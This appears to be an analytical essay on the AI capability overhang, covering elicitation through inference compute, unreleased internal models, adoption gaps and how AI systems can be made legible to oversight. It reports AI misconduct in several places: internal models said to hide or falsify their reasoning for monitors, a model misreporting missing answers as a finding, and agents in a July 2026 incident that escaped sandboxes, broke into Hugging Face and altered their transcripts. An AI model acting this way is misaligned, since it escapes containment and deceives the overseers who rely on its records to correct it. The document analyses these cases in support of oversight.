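The most systematic study of inference compute is *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), published in June 2026 by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. It tested Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 from Anthropic and GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4 from OpenAI on five benchmarks. Each model had a much larger token budget than usual and could submit up to 999 answers per attempt. When the context window filled up, summaries replaced older parts of the work. Each model attempted every task five times with feedback and five times without. The feedback showed whether each answer was correct, and the attempt ended at the first correct one. On HealthBench, which awards partial credit, the feedback was the model's score. Without feedback, the model saw only a confirmation that its answer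 had been saved.

The gains below compare the usual published budget (its upper end, where there is a range) with the study's limit, averaged over the six models:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual budget (tokens) | Study's limit (tokens) | Gain without feedback (points) | Gain with feedback (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench (work on a computer's command line) | 86 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 1.2 |
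| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 100 | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.4 | 11.9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 8.3 | 15.5 |
| HealthBench Hard (medical conversations) | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The other two benchmarks were in cybersecurity, and the institute took their results from earlier tests of a partly different set of models. The first consisted of 71 break-in exercises with a limit of 50 million tokens, and all ten models were still improving when they reached it. The second, The Last Ones, was a simulated 32-step attack on a network with a limit of 100 million tokens, and three of the five models were still improving at that limit.

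The results in the table differ partly because the institute raised each benchmark's budget by a different amount. HealthBench got about 600 times its usual budget and FrontierMath ten times, but TerminalBench got only 1.4 times. All six models' scores on TerminalBench were still rising at the limit, so the gain of just over one point is weak evidence of what a tenfold increase would do. Extra length most clearly failed to help on HealthBench, where every model had levelled off within the usual budget.

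Telling a model whether its answer is right encourages it to keep working, but also lets it find the correct answer by elimination. If a question has ten plausible answers and the model has no idea which is correct, its first guess has a 10% chance of being right, but it will eventually find the answer if it can keep guessing and is told each time that it was wrong. The institute left out multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. On that benchmark, allowing repeated answers added 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 without.

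The scores without feedback also overstate what a user would get, because the study counted an attempt as successful if any answer along the way was correct, and a user would not know which answer to trust. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer, success rates fell on most benchmarks, with the largest drop on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

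Which figure to use depends on the task. Feedback is realistic when the user can easily check the answer, as a programmer can by running tests. For a patient asking about a symptom, even the figure without feedback may be too high.

McFadyen and colleagues also split the same total budget among ten attempts. The average success rate rose from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam and from 50% to 78% on HealthBench, where they counted anything above a middling score as a success. So more attempts may raise scores on a benchmark even when longer work barely does. These gains again count the best of the ten attempts, so they depend on someone being able to identify it. In mathematics and coding, splitting the budget helped much less, and the newest models sometimes did better with a single long attempt.

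Under the study's protocol, extra elicitation did not let older models match newer ones. Later models solved a larger share of tasks on all six benchmarks analyzed for this, and on most of those benchmarks the gains were concentrated in harder tasks. Opus 4 and GPT-5, the oldest of the six main models, stopped improving on FrontierMath at smaller budgets than most of their successors. That suggests much of the progress between generations was new ability that extra computation could not have drawn out of the older models. But it also means a test with a small fixed budget will understate the newest models' abilities the most.

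The true gaps may be larger than the study found, because it used a single, simple harness and a determined team might get more out of the same models. Some of its numbers may also be unreliable. FrontierMath had only 12 tasks, so each was worth about 8 points, and the average gain was 11.7 points, plus or minus 11.0. Newer models may also have seen some of those problems in training. All the models date from April 2026 or earlier, and both companies have since released stronger ones.

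### DeepSeek's samples and the dispute over what remains

Light training has sometimes brought out enough ability to raise test scores by far more than a few points. In January 2025, DeepSeek turned ordinary open models from the Qwen and Llama families into reasoning models, which made them much better at mathematics and coding without further pre-training. It used 800,000 training samples made with the help of R1, a reasoning model that it released at the same time.

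Much of this ability can fairly be called latent, since the original models already contained a great deal of mathematics and programming. But DeepSeek, the first company to need the samples, had to build a strong reasoner before it could produce them. The samples may also have taught the smaller models methods they would never have produced otherwise. One way to check would be to sample the original models thousands of times and look for similar solutions. Whether the ability was latent or taught matters less to a safety tester. Either way, a test of one of these open models in late 2024 would have missed what anyone could get from it a few months later, and the developer could not have recalled the copies already in circulation.

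Researchers argued in 2025 about how much more capability overhang there was to find. Gabriel, who had studied open models at the company Conjecture, thought there was a lot, because companies were racing to build new models instead of studying the ones they had. He expected people to underestimate the overhang because they tend to treat unknown abilities as if they did not exist. He also thought it was difficult to measure, because research into what a model can do tends to produce methods that make the next model stronger. But without that research, a pause in AI development could begin without anyone knowing how far existing models might still improve.

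The person who gave the most detailed reply thought the overhang had stayed the same or shrunk since GPT-4, because reinforcement learning had already drawn out most of the easily reached abilities. Developers train models on tasks with checkable answers, and there is no obvious reason for this training to leave much ability unused on those tasks. It might draw out less of a model's ability on messier tasks, but a cautious tester could assume that the model would do as well on them as on checkable ones. Very heavy spending on computation might give current models the abilities of models 6 to 12 months away. The respondent still thought that more effort might make models considerably more helpful to someone building a biological weapon.

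Another participant noted that METR had spent considerable effort improving its agents' harnesses and had gained less than it would have by waiting six months for companies to train better models. Others said that current models seemed to fail at difficult programming because they lacked intelligence, not because their harnesses were poor. Gabriel replied that people three years earlier could not have named the coming improvements either, so failing to think of examples proves little. One supporter noted that companies had put far less effort into agents that run a shop or use a web browser than into coding agents, and attributed many of the shop and browser agents' mistakes to poor elicitation.

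For coding, the 2026 experiments mostly support the replies. Strong models with basic tools gained little from cleverer harnesses, and older models given larger budgets did not catch up with newer ones. Gabriel's case is stronger in cybersecurity, where scores were still rising at 50 million tokens, and perhaps in general assistant work, if Starace's result holds with reasoning switched on. Nobody has directly tested the estimate of 6 to 12 months. A direct test would require running an old model at roughly the cost of a human expert's time and finding which later model it matched.

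Gabriel also argued, too strongly, that safety frameworks, the policies in which companies say what they will do if a model becomes dangerous, take no account of the overhang. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded companies on how they allow for improvements after training. One company acknowledged that automated AI research might lead to unexpected improvements, but it received only 25% for this item because it explained so little about how its tests allowed for them. The graders wanted more detail on reasoning models in particular, since users can often improve those just by paying for more computation.

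Davidson and colleagues had already proposed a remedy in 2023, a "safety buffer" that triggers protective measures before a model reaches the dangerous level. If a score of 50% on some test marks the danger point and better elicitation might add 12 points, the company would act at 38%. Twelve points is about the average gain the UK institute found on its two most responsive benchmarks. But a single average would be a poor guide, because scores on some of its other benchmarks barely improved and the cybersecurity scores were still rising.

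### Models that companies keep to themselves

Outsiders cannot test a model they are not allowed to use. The clearest evidence about such models comes from Anthropic's risk report of August 2026, which described an internal system called Model 2. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), staff used it heavily for coding, agent work and producing data, and the company had no plans to release it. Anthropic said it routinely trains exploratory models that it does not intend to sell. It described Model 2 as a noticeable improvement for many internal tasks, though a smaller step than from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos earlier in the year.

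The size of the gap depends on the measure. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) reviewed the figures and found Model 2 only 1.5 points ahead on a general index of capability, or about a month of progress. On a test of how well a model could stand in for Anthropic's own researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8%, against 50.3% for Mythos 5. Model 2 may be specialized, since a company that wants help with its research has little reason to make an internal model good at everything.

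Anthropic was also less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier assessments, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. So the release gap can include an elicitation gap. Even the developer may know only a lower bound on what its internal model can do, and people outside the company learn that bound a month or more late. The report published in mid-August covered events up to 15 July.

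A company can close the release gap for some of a model's abilities and leave it open for others, as OpenAI planned to do with Astra. In August 2026 OpenAI slowed the model's release because it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" level in OpenAI's safety framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Two weeks later OpenAI said that Astra had reached that level in cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that OpenAI still planned to release Astra broadly, but would limit its strongest cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers at first. The release gap would then be larger for the public than for those testers.

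By late November the gap seemed to have grown again. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed these could be released safely. Staff were arguing about whether to keep future frontier models for internal use, and even whether to train new ones. The sources said the models had been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and that some models hid their reasoning or wrote a false account of it for the people monitoring them.

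Neither company denied this in its response to Mills. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe" and that it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company. But the sources were anonymous and gave no measurements, and outsiders can't tell how many employees "many" means. Their fear is also weak evidence about the size of the gap in ability, because a model only slightly more capable than its predecessor may still be much harder to control if it has learned to hide its actions.

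The strongest public evidence of ability is what the models have produced. Mills cites the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old, which an Anthropic mathematician proved with a research model the company had not released, and hundreds of other proofs that an internal OpenAI model helped to find. Outsiders can check a proof without access to the model that found it, so these results put a firm lower bound on what the internal models can do in mathematics, at least with experts working alongside them and a budget outsiders don't know. The results are much weaker evidence of ability in other kinds of work. Companies also choose which results to announce, so outsiders can't tell from the successes how often the same models fail.

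Some of the apparent gap is a difference in spending. Parekh (2026), in *AI: The Labs 'Live in the Future', and Fear It*, compared a research run at Anthropic, which used 31 million tokens in about 36 hours, with OpenAI's and Anthropic's consumer subscriptions. By Parekh's rough estimate, a subscriber who used a $200-a-month plan to the limit would get about 3 million tokens in the same time. But anyone willing to spend about $1,250 could buy 31 million tokens from the best public models at list price. To isolate the release gap, an outsider would have to give a public model the same budget and harness and set it the problems the internal model had solved. The test would have to happen before the solutions became public, because after that the public model could look them up.

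## How far everyday use trails what AI tools can do

People may also make little use of released models whose abilities are well known, which is the second half of premise 1. In the best-known measurement of this, OpenAI's January 2026 paper on ending the overhang compared how much reasoning ChatGPT did for different subscribers.

ChatGPT usually writes out more reasoning before it answers a hard question. OpenAI counted these reasoning tokens, which it called "thinking capabilities", to compare subscribers on its $20-a-month Plus plan, who all get the reasoning models automatically. A subscriber at the 95th percentile used seven times as many reasoning tokens as the median subscriber, and almost three times as many per message. So heavy users asked harder questions and also sent perhaps two or three times as many messages. The average OpenAI employee used 15 times as many reasoning tokens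 as the typical subscriber, even without counting work in Codex, the company's programming tool.

OpenAI compared more than 70 countries and found that subscribers in leading countries used three times as many reasoning tokens per person as subscribers in lagging countries. The differences were largest in demanding work. Users in Singapore sent more than three times as many coding messages as users in a typical country. For everyday requests such as looking up information, the leading countries were only 46% ahead.

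Some employees whose companies pay for ChatGPT have never tried parts of it. Among people who used the Enterprise version at least monthly, 19% had never tried data analysis, 14% had never tried reasoning and 12% had never tried search. The figures could also suggest quick uptake, since 86% had tried reasoning, a feature little more than a year old, though a single use is enough to count as having tried it.

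### What the token count measures

The sevenfold ratio measures how unevenly subscribers use the models. If every subscriber doubled their use, the ratio would still be seven, although people would be getting far more out of the same models. If the heaviest users cut back, the ratio would fall. It therefore fits Osborne's definition of the overhang, as a gap between users, better than the paper's own definition.

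Reasoning tokens also measure the computation people use more than the benefit they get. Someone who asks a vague question and has to rephrase it three times uses more tokens than someone who gets a good answer at once. As evidence that deeper use is more valuable, OpenAI cites a survey of 9,000 workers at almost 100 companies, in which those who used more advanced features reported saving more time. But workers whose jobs suit the tools would use them more and save more time, and the savings are the workers' own estimates. The paper's other evidence is anecdotal, such as a Dutch doctor who drafts replies to patients with ChatGPT and thinks it saves a third of her time.

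OpenAI argues that its figures are conservative because they leave out subscribers to the more expensive Pro plan and the abilities that software developers access directly. That is a fair point about the most the tools can do, but the adoption gap includes only what would be useful to the person concerned. A retired teacher who plans holidays with ChatGPT and never analyses a spreadsheet may have no gap at all. OpenAI's employees are an even worse guide to what others are missing, since building and testing AI is their job. The comparison is also between the average employee and the typical subscriber, and a few very heavy users can raise an average far above what is typical.

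The sample affects the comparison between countries. As OpenAI acknowledges, $20 a month is a larger share of income in a poorer country, so the people who pay it there may be unusually keen users. This could partly explain why Pakistan, Morocco and Vietnam had the highest average use of reasoning.

OpenAI's executives have described the result less carefully than the paper did. Sarah Friar, the finance chief, wrote that frontier users use "seven times the amount of intelligence" that the average user does, as Estrada (2026) reported in *There's a 'mismatch' between AI's abilities and the value companies are capturing*. The paper compared heavy users' token counts with the median user's.

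### How common regular use is

The technology analyst Benedict Evans, in *How will OpenAI compete?*, described ChatGPT's use as "a mile wide but an inch deep". It had 800 to 900 million weekly users, but only 5% of users paid, and 80% had sent fewer than 1,000 messages in 2025. Evans inferred that most people used it a couple of times a week at most. But a user who sent just under 1,000 messages, at five per conversation, could still have had almost 200 conversations, or nearly four a week, and someone who joined in October had only three months to send any. Most users probably sent far fewer than 1,000 messages, but the published figure doesn't show how many they sent.

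Use has since become more regular. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, reported in October that near-daily use of AI had more than doubled. In a 2026 survey cited in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), more than 70% of developers said they used AI every day.

Researchers can also look for traces of AI in the code itself instead of relying on what people report. *Who is using AI to code?* (2025) applied a classifier to more than 80 million contributions to open-source projects between 2019 and 2024. It estimated that AI wrote about 29% of the Python functions contributed by developers in the United States, but that their output rose by only 3.6%. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found traceable AI use in 17% of recent pull requests (proposed code changes) at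 open-source AI projects. That is a minimum, since programmers can paste in AI-written code without leaving a trace. At the company that He and colleagues studied, where staff label AI-assisted changes, the share was about 90% by April 2026.

The adoption gap can grow even while use is rising, because the tools keep getting cheaper. Stewart reports an estimate that the cost of a fixed level of AI performance fell by about 47% a quarter over three years, or roughly 13-fold a year. Suppose a landlord would gain $5 from having an AI agent compare each repair bill with the contract, but the computation costs $13. There is no adoption gap, because the landlord would lose money by using the agent. A year later the same job costs $1, so there is a gap if the landlord still isn't using it.

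### Three explanations and what they predict

People who study the gap disagree about why it exists. The main explanations lead to different expectations about what would close it.

| Main cause | Effect of a better model alone | Where use would be heaviest |
|---|---|---|
| People and firms are slow to learn and reorganise | Small at first, because the work around the tool stays the same | New firms and projects, and people with a lot of practice |
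| The tools are too unreliable | A sharp rise once errors on a task become tolerable | Work that someone can check cheaply |
| The product meets no daily need | Small, unless someone builds a different product | Jobs with a tool made for them |

The history of electricity favours the first explanation. The economist Paul David traced how slowly American factories switched to it. Commercial power stations opened in the early 1880s, but electric motors still supplied less than 5% of factories' mechanical power at the end of the century, and took another two decades to reach about half. Many owners had replaced the steam engine with one large motor that turned the same shafts and belts. The big gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the flow of work. Computers followed a similar course. As He and colleagues recount, large investments in computing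 from the 1970s to the 1990s raised productivity only where firms also reorganised work, trained people and let more of them make decisions.

When firms adopt a new technology, their measured productivity can fall before it rises, a pattern the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call the productivity J-curve. Suppose a firm of 100 people assigns eight of them to clean up its data and rewrite its procedures for AI. For a year, recorded output per worker falls by about 8%, because the accounts treat the eight salaries as a cost but don't count the new procedures as output. Later, output rises above its old level. But a firm wasting its money on a useless tool would look the same in the first year, which makes the J-curve hard to use as a defence of AI.

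OpenAI's executives mostly favour this explanation. Friar called deployment a problem of change management and said it depends on returns, clean data and simpler systems. According to Semafor's *AI's challenge is not the tech, but the user* (2026), the company's chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, thinks workers give AI tasks that are too small, such as a web search, or far too big.

If the tools are unreliable, on the other hand, staying away from them may be sensible. Suppose a task takes a person five hours, checking an AI draft takes one hour, and a bad draft has to be thrown away. If a share *p* of the drafts are good, the expected time with the tool is:

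1 + (1 − *p*) × 5 hours

This is less than five hours only if *p* is above 20%, the checking time divided by the time to do the work. If checking takes four hours, *p* has to be above 80%. The calculation leaves out drafts that are worth repairing and mistakes that the checker misses, but it shows why the same model can save a lot of time for a programmer with automatic tests and none for a lawyer who has to reread every case it cites.

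Evans offers the third explanation. He thinks OpenAI talks about a capability gap to avoid admitting that it lacks product-market fit, meaning a product that people want enough to keep using. A better model won't necessarily help people who can't think of anything to do with ChatGPT this week. They may not know what to type into an empty text box, or a chatbot may be the wrong product for their needs. Evans expects much of the value to come from new applications that other companies build on the models.

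Simo's plans for OpenAI's products suggest that the gap is partly due to how those products are designed. She wants ChatGPT to remember what users are trying to do, connect to the other services they rely on and offer help before they ask. OpenAI would have less reason to change the product so much if users only needed to learn what to type.

All three explanations predict heavy use among programmers, who can test AI output, have tools made for their work, and are used to learning new ones. Their heavy use therefore does not settle the dispute, and direct tests of reliability are more informative.

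### Whether the tools are good enough for the work

Epoch AI gave models some of its own staff's work, and Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded the results in *We tried to automate Epoch* against the standards they apply to employees. In the October round, six models attempted 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model.

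Hong and colleagues warn that this does not put the models 65% of the way to automation, since they may have met the easier criteria. In one failure, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models with a token budget so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported the missing answers as a key finding about those models' abilities. A manager who read only the summary would have been misled, and finding the mistake would have meant going back through the experiment.

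In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that newer models also failed to meet the standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two score about the same on Epoch's benchmark index. Buyers who choose a model by its benchmark scores may therefore be disappointed even if they use it skillfully. The models also preferred their own output to better work by people, which makes it harder to reduce human checking by having a model do it.

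The finding that no model met the standard on any task somewhat understates what the models can do. Epoch had already removed one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. If a test excludes the tasks that models have mastered, they will always fail the ones that remain. The chart task is also useful evidence about adoption. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work, and it began doing so once the tool was good enough, as the reliability explanation predicts.

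OpenAI's paper cited better results for professional work. On GDPval, a benchmark of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, frontier models completed about 70% of tasks to the level of industry experts. Epoch tested newer models, which should have done better still. The tasks probably explain part of the difference, because Epoch's required models to gather context and handle the complications its staff face. Epoch is also a small research group with unusual work, so an office that mainly writes routine letters could find the same models adequate.

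In *Humanity's First Exam*, Google researchers Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested models on much easier questions. They wrote 136 groups of four closely related prompts, such as a request to count the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them, and gave each prompt six times to each of 18 models. From the answers, they estimated the chance that a model would get at least one answer right, and the chance that it would get all 16 right, if it tried each prompt in a group four times.

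The best five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. They got at least one of the 16 answers right in every group, and all 16 right in an average of 86% of groups. Cheaper models were far less consistent. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite got at least one answer right in 99% of groups but all 16 right in only 19%. A person who mostly uses free or cheap AI products may have good reason to trust AI less than a researcher with the best model does.

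For a business, it matters whether errors recur. GPT-6.2 Astra was right 97.8% of the time. If its errors had been random, it would have got 16 in a row right about 70% of the time, but it did so 92% of the time because most of its errors were on a few prompts that it got wrong on every try. A company can find errors like these by testing and avoid using the model for that work. Across all 18 models, though, roughly half of the shortfall came from prompts that a model got right only sometimes, and a single test can easily miss those.

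The results also look less bad when compared with human performance. People who tried the original prompt in each group without tools were right 91% of the time. If they did equally well on all four versions, and their mistakes were independent, they would get all four right 68% of the time. Kelly and colleagues did not test people on whole groups. They also chose prompts that at least one earlier model had failed, so the error rates overstate how often models fail at simple tasks in general.

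People and models make different mistakes. Models were weakest at reading images, which accounted for 73% of their wrong answers, while people were weakest at mathematics and logic. The best nine models got everything right in 83% to 97% of text-only groups, compared with 64% to 89% of groups with images. Offices have long experience checking for human errors, but a supervisor may not think to check whether a model has counted the boxes in a photograph correctly. This would most affect firms that work from scans, drawings and charts.

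The same experiments support part of OpenAI's case. Gemini 3.6 Flash was fully consistent in 8% of groups with reasoning switched off, compared with 45% at its high setting, so an employee who never turns on reasoning may be missing a lot. But the low setting gave 78% of that improvement. GPT-6.2 Astra used an average of 204 reasoning tokens per answer, while OpenAI's much weaker GPT-6 Luna used 1,545. These results suggest that the number of tokens a person uses is a poor guide to how much they get from AI.

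Unreliability probably explains less of the gap than it did a year ago. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, writes that the best models' remaining weaknesses are no longer simple errors or hallucinations, which makes them harder to describe. He considers Fable 5.2 close to matching most experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, but notes that computer work is only one part of most jobs. A model could do that part perfectly without much changing the rest of the job or how quickly it gets done.

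### More code, but not much more software

Software development is the best place to see what heavy use achieves, because programmers have taken up AI quickly and leave detailed records. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) compares three generations of tools, using records of AI use and of activity on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, from more than 100,000 developers. Developers with autocomplete, which suggests the next few lines, saved 40% more changes to their code. The cumulative increase was 140% with agents that work alongside the developer and 180% with agents that work on their own.

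Much less of this reached users. According to MIT Sloan's summary of the paper, developers started only 50% more projects and put out 30% more releases. In four app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found a moderate increase in new apps and no increase in total usage.

They attribute the loss to the people who have to decide, review and coordinate before software can ship. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that one is a poor replacement for the other. A standard formula shows how strong this effect can be. Let *A* be the amount of AI-assisted coding and *H* the human effort on everything else, both starting at 1, and give them equal weight (an assumption made here only for illustration):

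Output = (½ × *A*⁻³ + ½ × *H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

The exponent −3 is 1 − 1/0.25, where 0.25 is the elasticity. If coding rises by 180%, to 2.8, while human effort stays the same, output rises to 1.24. Even unlimited coding would not raise it past 1.26. Under these assumptions, the developers would gain almost nothing more from using AI more heavily for code, but a lot from anything that sped up the rest of the work.

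He and colleagues studied a company whose technology chief told its engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by the number of pull requests merged into the company's code. They had records for 802 developers and compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI. To account for general trends, they compared these changes with the output of colleagues whose AI use did not change in the same months. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, so the company reached its target in the tenth month.

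Little changed when the order went out. Developers' output rose by about 12% when they started using AI, and the more they went on to use it, the higher their output was. The researchers link an increase of about 1.5 times to the developers' own use. The rest of the increase came in early 2026, when everyone's output rose together, and the researchers cannot tell how much of that was due to AI.

The pattern gives some support to the view that firms need time to learn and reorganise. The gain was about 44% in code repositories created since 2022 and only 12% in older ones, much as electric motors helped most in factories designed for them. AI users also did not pull further ahead of non-users after any of three new models came out, although few non-users remained for comparison. But time alone added little, with the average gain rising from 1.32 times three months after adoption to 1.41 times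 after nine. The heaviest users tripled their output while the lightest gained nothing, but it is unclear whether heavy use raised output or productive developers simply found more uses for the tool.

The company's spending is another reason to distrust token counts. Between July 2025 and April 2026, its monthly spending on Claude Code, a coding agent, rose about 20-fold, from $42 to $856 per developer. By OpenAI's measure, these developers would have closed most of a very large gap between everyday use and what the tools can do. Over the same months, pull requests per developer rose about 1.7-fold.

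Pull requests are also not finished products. The extra pull requests at this company were larger than earlier ones and included proportionally more new features and bug fixes, so the engineers were not just splitting up their work to meet the target. He and his colleagues still could not say what the added code was worth. They consider the company a nearly ideal case, with unlimited AI budgets and many new projects, and expect most firms to gain less.

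Code review was the main obstacle there, and it seems to be an obstacle elsewhere too. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) studied 718 firms and found that AI made coding more productive, but software output did not rise to match. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer, reviewers commented more and a larger share of changes needed revision.

Part of the adoption gap in software therefore comes from reviewers' limited time, since the engineers already use AI tools heavily. This weakens premise 1 as a claim about unused ability, because more training in prompting would not raise output much. But output could rise quickly if firms found a way to bypass the reviewers.

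The company in He and colleagues' study shifted some of its code review from people to automated tools. Automated reviewers checked about 19% of pull requests at first and 84% by the end, while the share that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. By then, about four in five pull requests received no written comment from a human reviewer. The proportion of changes that engineers later reversed did not rise, but this measure misses defects that nobody noticed.

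## What it takes to make an AI system legible

A manager can run a software department using counts of merged and reversed code changes without learning that one change made customers' passwords easier to steal. Large institutions have long relied on simplified descriptions like these. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James C. Scott examined what institutions gain and lose by relying on them.

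### Scott's forests

Scott's term "legibility" describes what a state gains when it replaces a complicated local reality with a description that distant officials can count and compare. Censuses, permanent surnames and standard measures do this. Scott accepted that nearly all analysis needs some simplification, but the choice of what to measure also determines what is left out. *Meaning Is Not A Metric* (2025) restates this point in terms of standard metrics, which make some kinds of information legible and others illegible.

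Scott's best-known case is forestry in Prussia and Saxony in the late eighteenth century. Officials wanted to know how much timber, and therefore how much revenue, a forest would yield. Johann Gottlieb Beckmann sent assistants through a sample plot with nails in five colours, one for each size of tree. They put a nail in every tree, and he used the number left over to calculate how many trees of each size there were. Mathematicians then worked out the volume of a standard tree of each size, so foresters could estimate the timber in a whole forest from tables. The tables left out the fodder, fruit, medicines and kindling that peasants took from the same forest.

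Foresters then remade the forest to suit the tables. They cleared the underbrush and planted straight rows of trees of the same age, often only Norway spruce. The first crop, which could take 80 years to mature, grew extremely well, but Scott quotes an estimate that production then fell by 20% to 30% over two or three generations. The underbrush and dead wood had helped build the soil, and the uniform rows suffered more from storms and pests. The foresters had measured the timber accurately, but they took about a century to learn that its growth also depended on things they had not measured.

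The peasants knew much of what the forest tables omitted, so an official could have asked them. But when a company reduces an AI agent to a test score and a list of approved uses, nobody may know the rest, because the developer did not design the model's abilities and may not have found them all.

### What there is to read, and who reads it

Someone trying to understand an AI system can look at the model's internal workings, at its behaviour, or at the whole system of model, harness, permissions and users. Suppose an insurer uses the same model to draft letters and to send payments. The model's internal workings are identical in both jobs, and its test scores may be too, but it can empty an account only in the second.

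The harness can also change what the system can do. Riegler and colleagues cite an experiment in which one model's pass rate on 89 command-line tasks ranged from 20% to 80%, depending on which publicly ranked harness it ran in. That range is far wider than the differences Vats and Golev found, so the low end may partly reflect poor harnesses. Still, a buyer who knows only the model's name could badly misjudge what the system can do.

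Governments can make the same mistake. Anthropic said the June 2026 export-control directive was a response to a "jailbreak", a way around a model's safeguards, that essentially consisted of asking a model to read some code and fix its flaws. It added that other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. The finding concerned the combination of a model, a prompt and a task. There was no agreed way to measure how much danger that combination added, and the government restricted the models because it had no other tool.

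Riegler and colleagues argue that the duty to assess a system should fall on whoever controls it, shapes its behaviour and can foresee what it will do. In their experiments, that was the party that built the harness. They draw on Cobbe, Veale and Singh, who found that each firm in an AI supply chain can see little beyond the firms it deals with directly. A small harness builder, however, may have no access to the model's internals and no money for serious testing. The model's developer has both, but cannot test every harness its customers will build. The model and the system therefore have to be assessed separately, and a good result for one does not remove the need to assess the other.

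People in different roles also need different things to understand an AI system. A developer has the parameters and the training data, while an outside evaluator has whatever the developer agrees to share. The firm that deploys the system knows its customers and the permissions it has granted, which the developer may never learn. A regulator may have legal power to demand access, as the European Commission now does for the largest general-purpose models, but it also needs staff who can understand what they receive. A person refused a benefit needs to know that an AI system was involved and how to challenge the result.

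Making a system legible to officials does not automatically help that person. For *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026), researchers interviewed nine members of North Carolina's AI Leadership Council and read 49 governance documents from 19 states. North Carolina's agencies already have a duty to make their own AI systems visible and to give notice, but residents have no right to insist on notice, and the provisions for challenging and correcting an AI decision are only advisory. The researchers warn that a state could gain legitimacy from such visibility before it protects anyone.

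### From an inventory to an intervention

An institution has to know that a system is running before it can find out anything else about it, and it has to be able to intervene if the knowledge is to be of use. Each step has its own instruments:

| What the institution needs | Main instruments | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| To know that a system is running | Inventory | Staff use an unregistered tool, or a supplier adds AI to existing software |
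| To know what it can do | Evaluations | The tests miss an ability or use a different harness |
| To know what it did | Logs, and incident reports from other users | Nobody can connect the records, or the system has altered them |
| To know why | Interpretability, and repeated runs with one fact changed | A convincing account is false |
| To stop or correct it | Permissions, a way to shut it down, and incident procedures | Nobody notices in time or has the authority to act |

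Audits apply to every row. An auditor can check whether the inventory is complete, whether the tests used the deployed version, and whether the shutdown works.

Suppose homeowners with slate roofs complain to the insurer about low offers. The inventory shows which version of the claims agent handled their files, and the evaluation records show that nobody tested it on slate. The logs contain the photographs and documents the agent used. Staff can use these to rerun the claims, changing only the roof, to see whether the offers rise. If they do, the insurer can stop using the agent for these claims and reopen the old ones. Staff can't run this test if the logs contain only the final offers.

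People can keep logs of an AI system and still be unable to interpret them. *The Khipu Problem* (2026) takes its name from the knotted cords on which Inca officials kept records. Many cords survive, but much of the skill of reading them has been lost. Similarly, when dozens of AI agents pass instructions to each other, a complete record of each agent may not show which instruction led to a payment. The paper proposes that systems preserve the connections between records. For AI used in government, *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) proposes a "Model and System Dossier", an expanded official record that auditors could examine. It also argues that AI itself could make government easier to understand by translating technical material for courts, legislators and the public.

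An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 shows how several of these steps can fail together. AI agents running a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) reviews the published investigations. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' written reasoning. The agents had looked for ways to falsify those transcripts. METR found small successful alterations in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated and could not rule out better falsifications.

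The investigators could not question the model that was mainly involved, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either. So they had a partly unreliable record of what the agents did and even weaker evidence of why. But the failure to intervene had a more ordinary cause, which was that OpenAI's current system for monitoring written reasoning was not running at the time. OpenAI said the system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

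### How far interpretability has come

An easy way to look into why a model did something is to read its written reasoning, but that reasoning may be incomplete or false. Interpretability researchers look instead at activations, the numbers a model computes between its input and its output. Amodei once compared the goal to a highly precise MRI scan that would fully reveal a model's inner workings.

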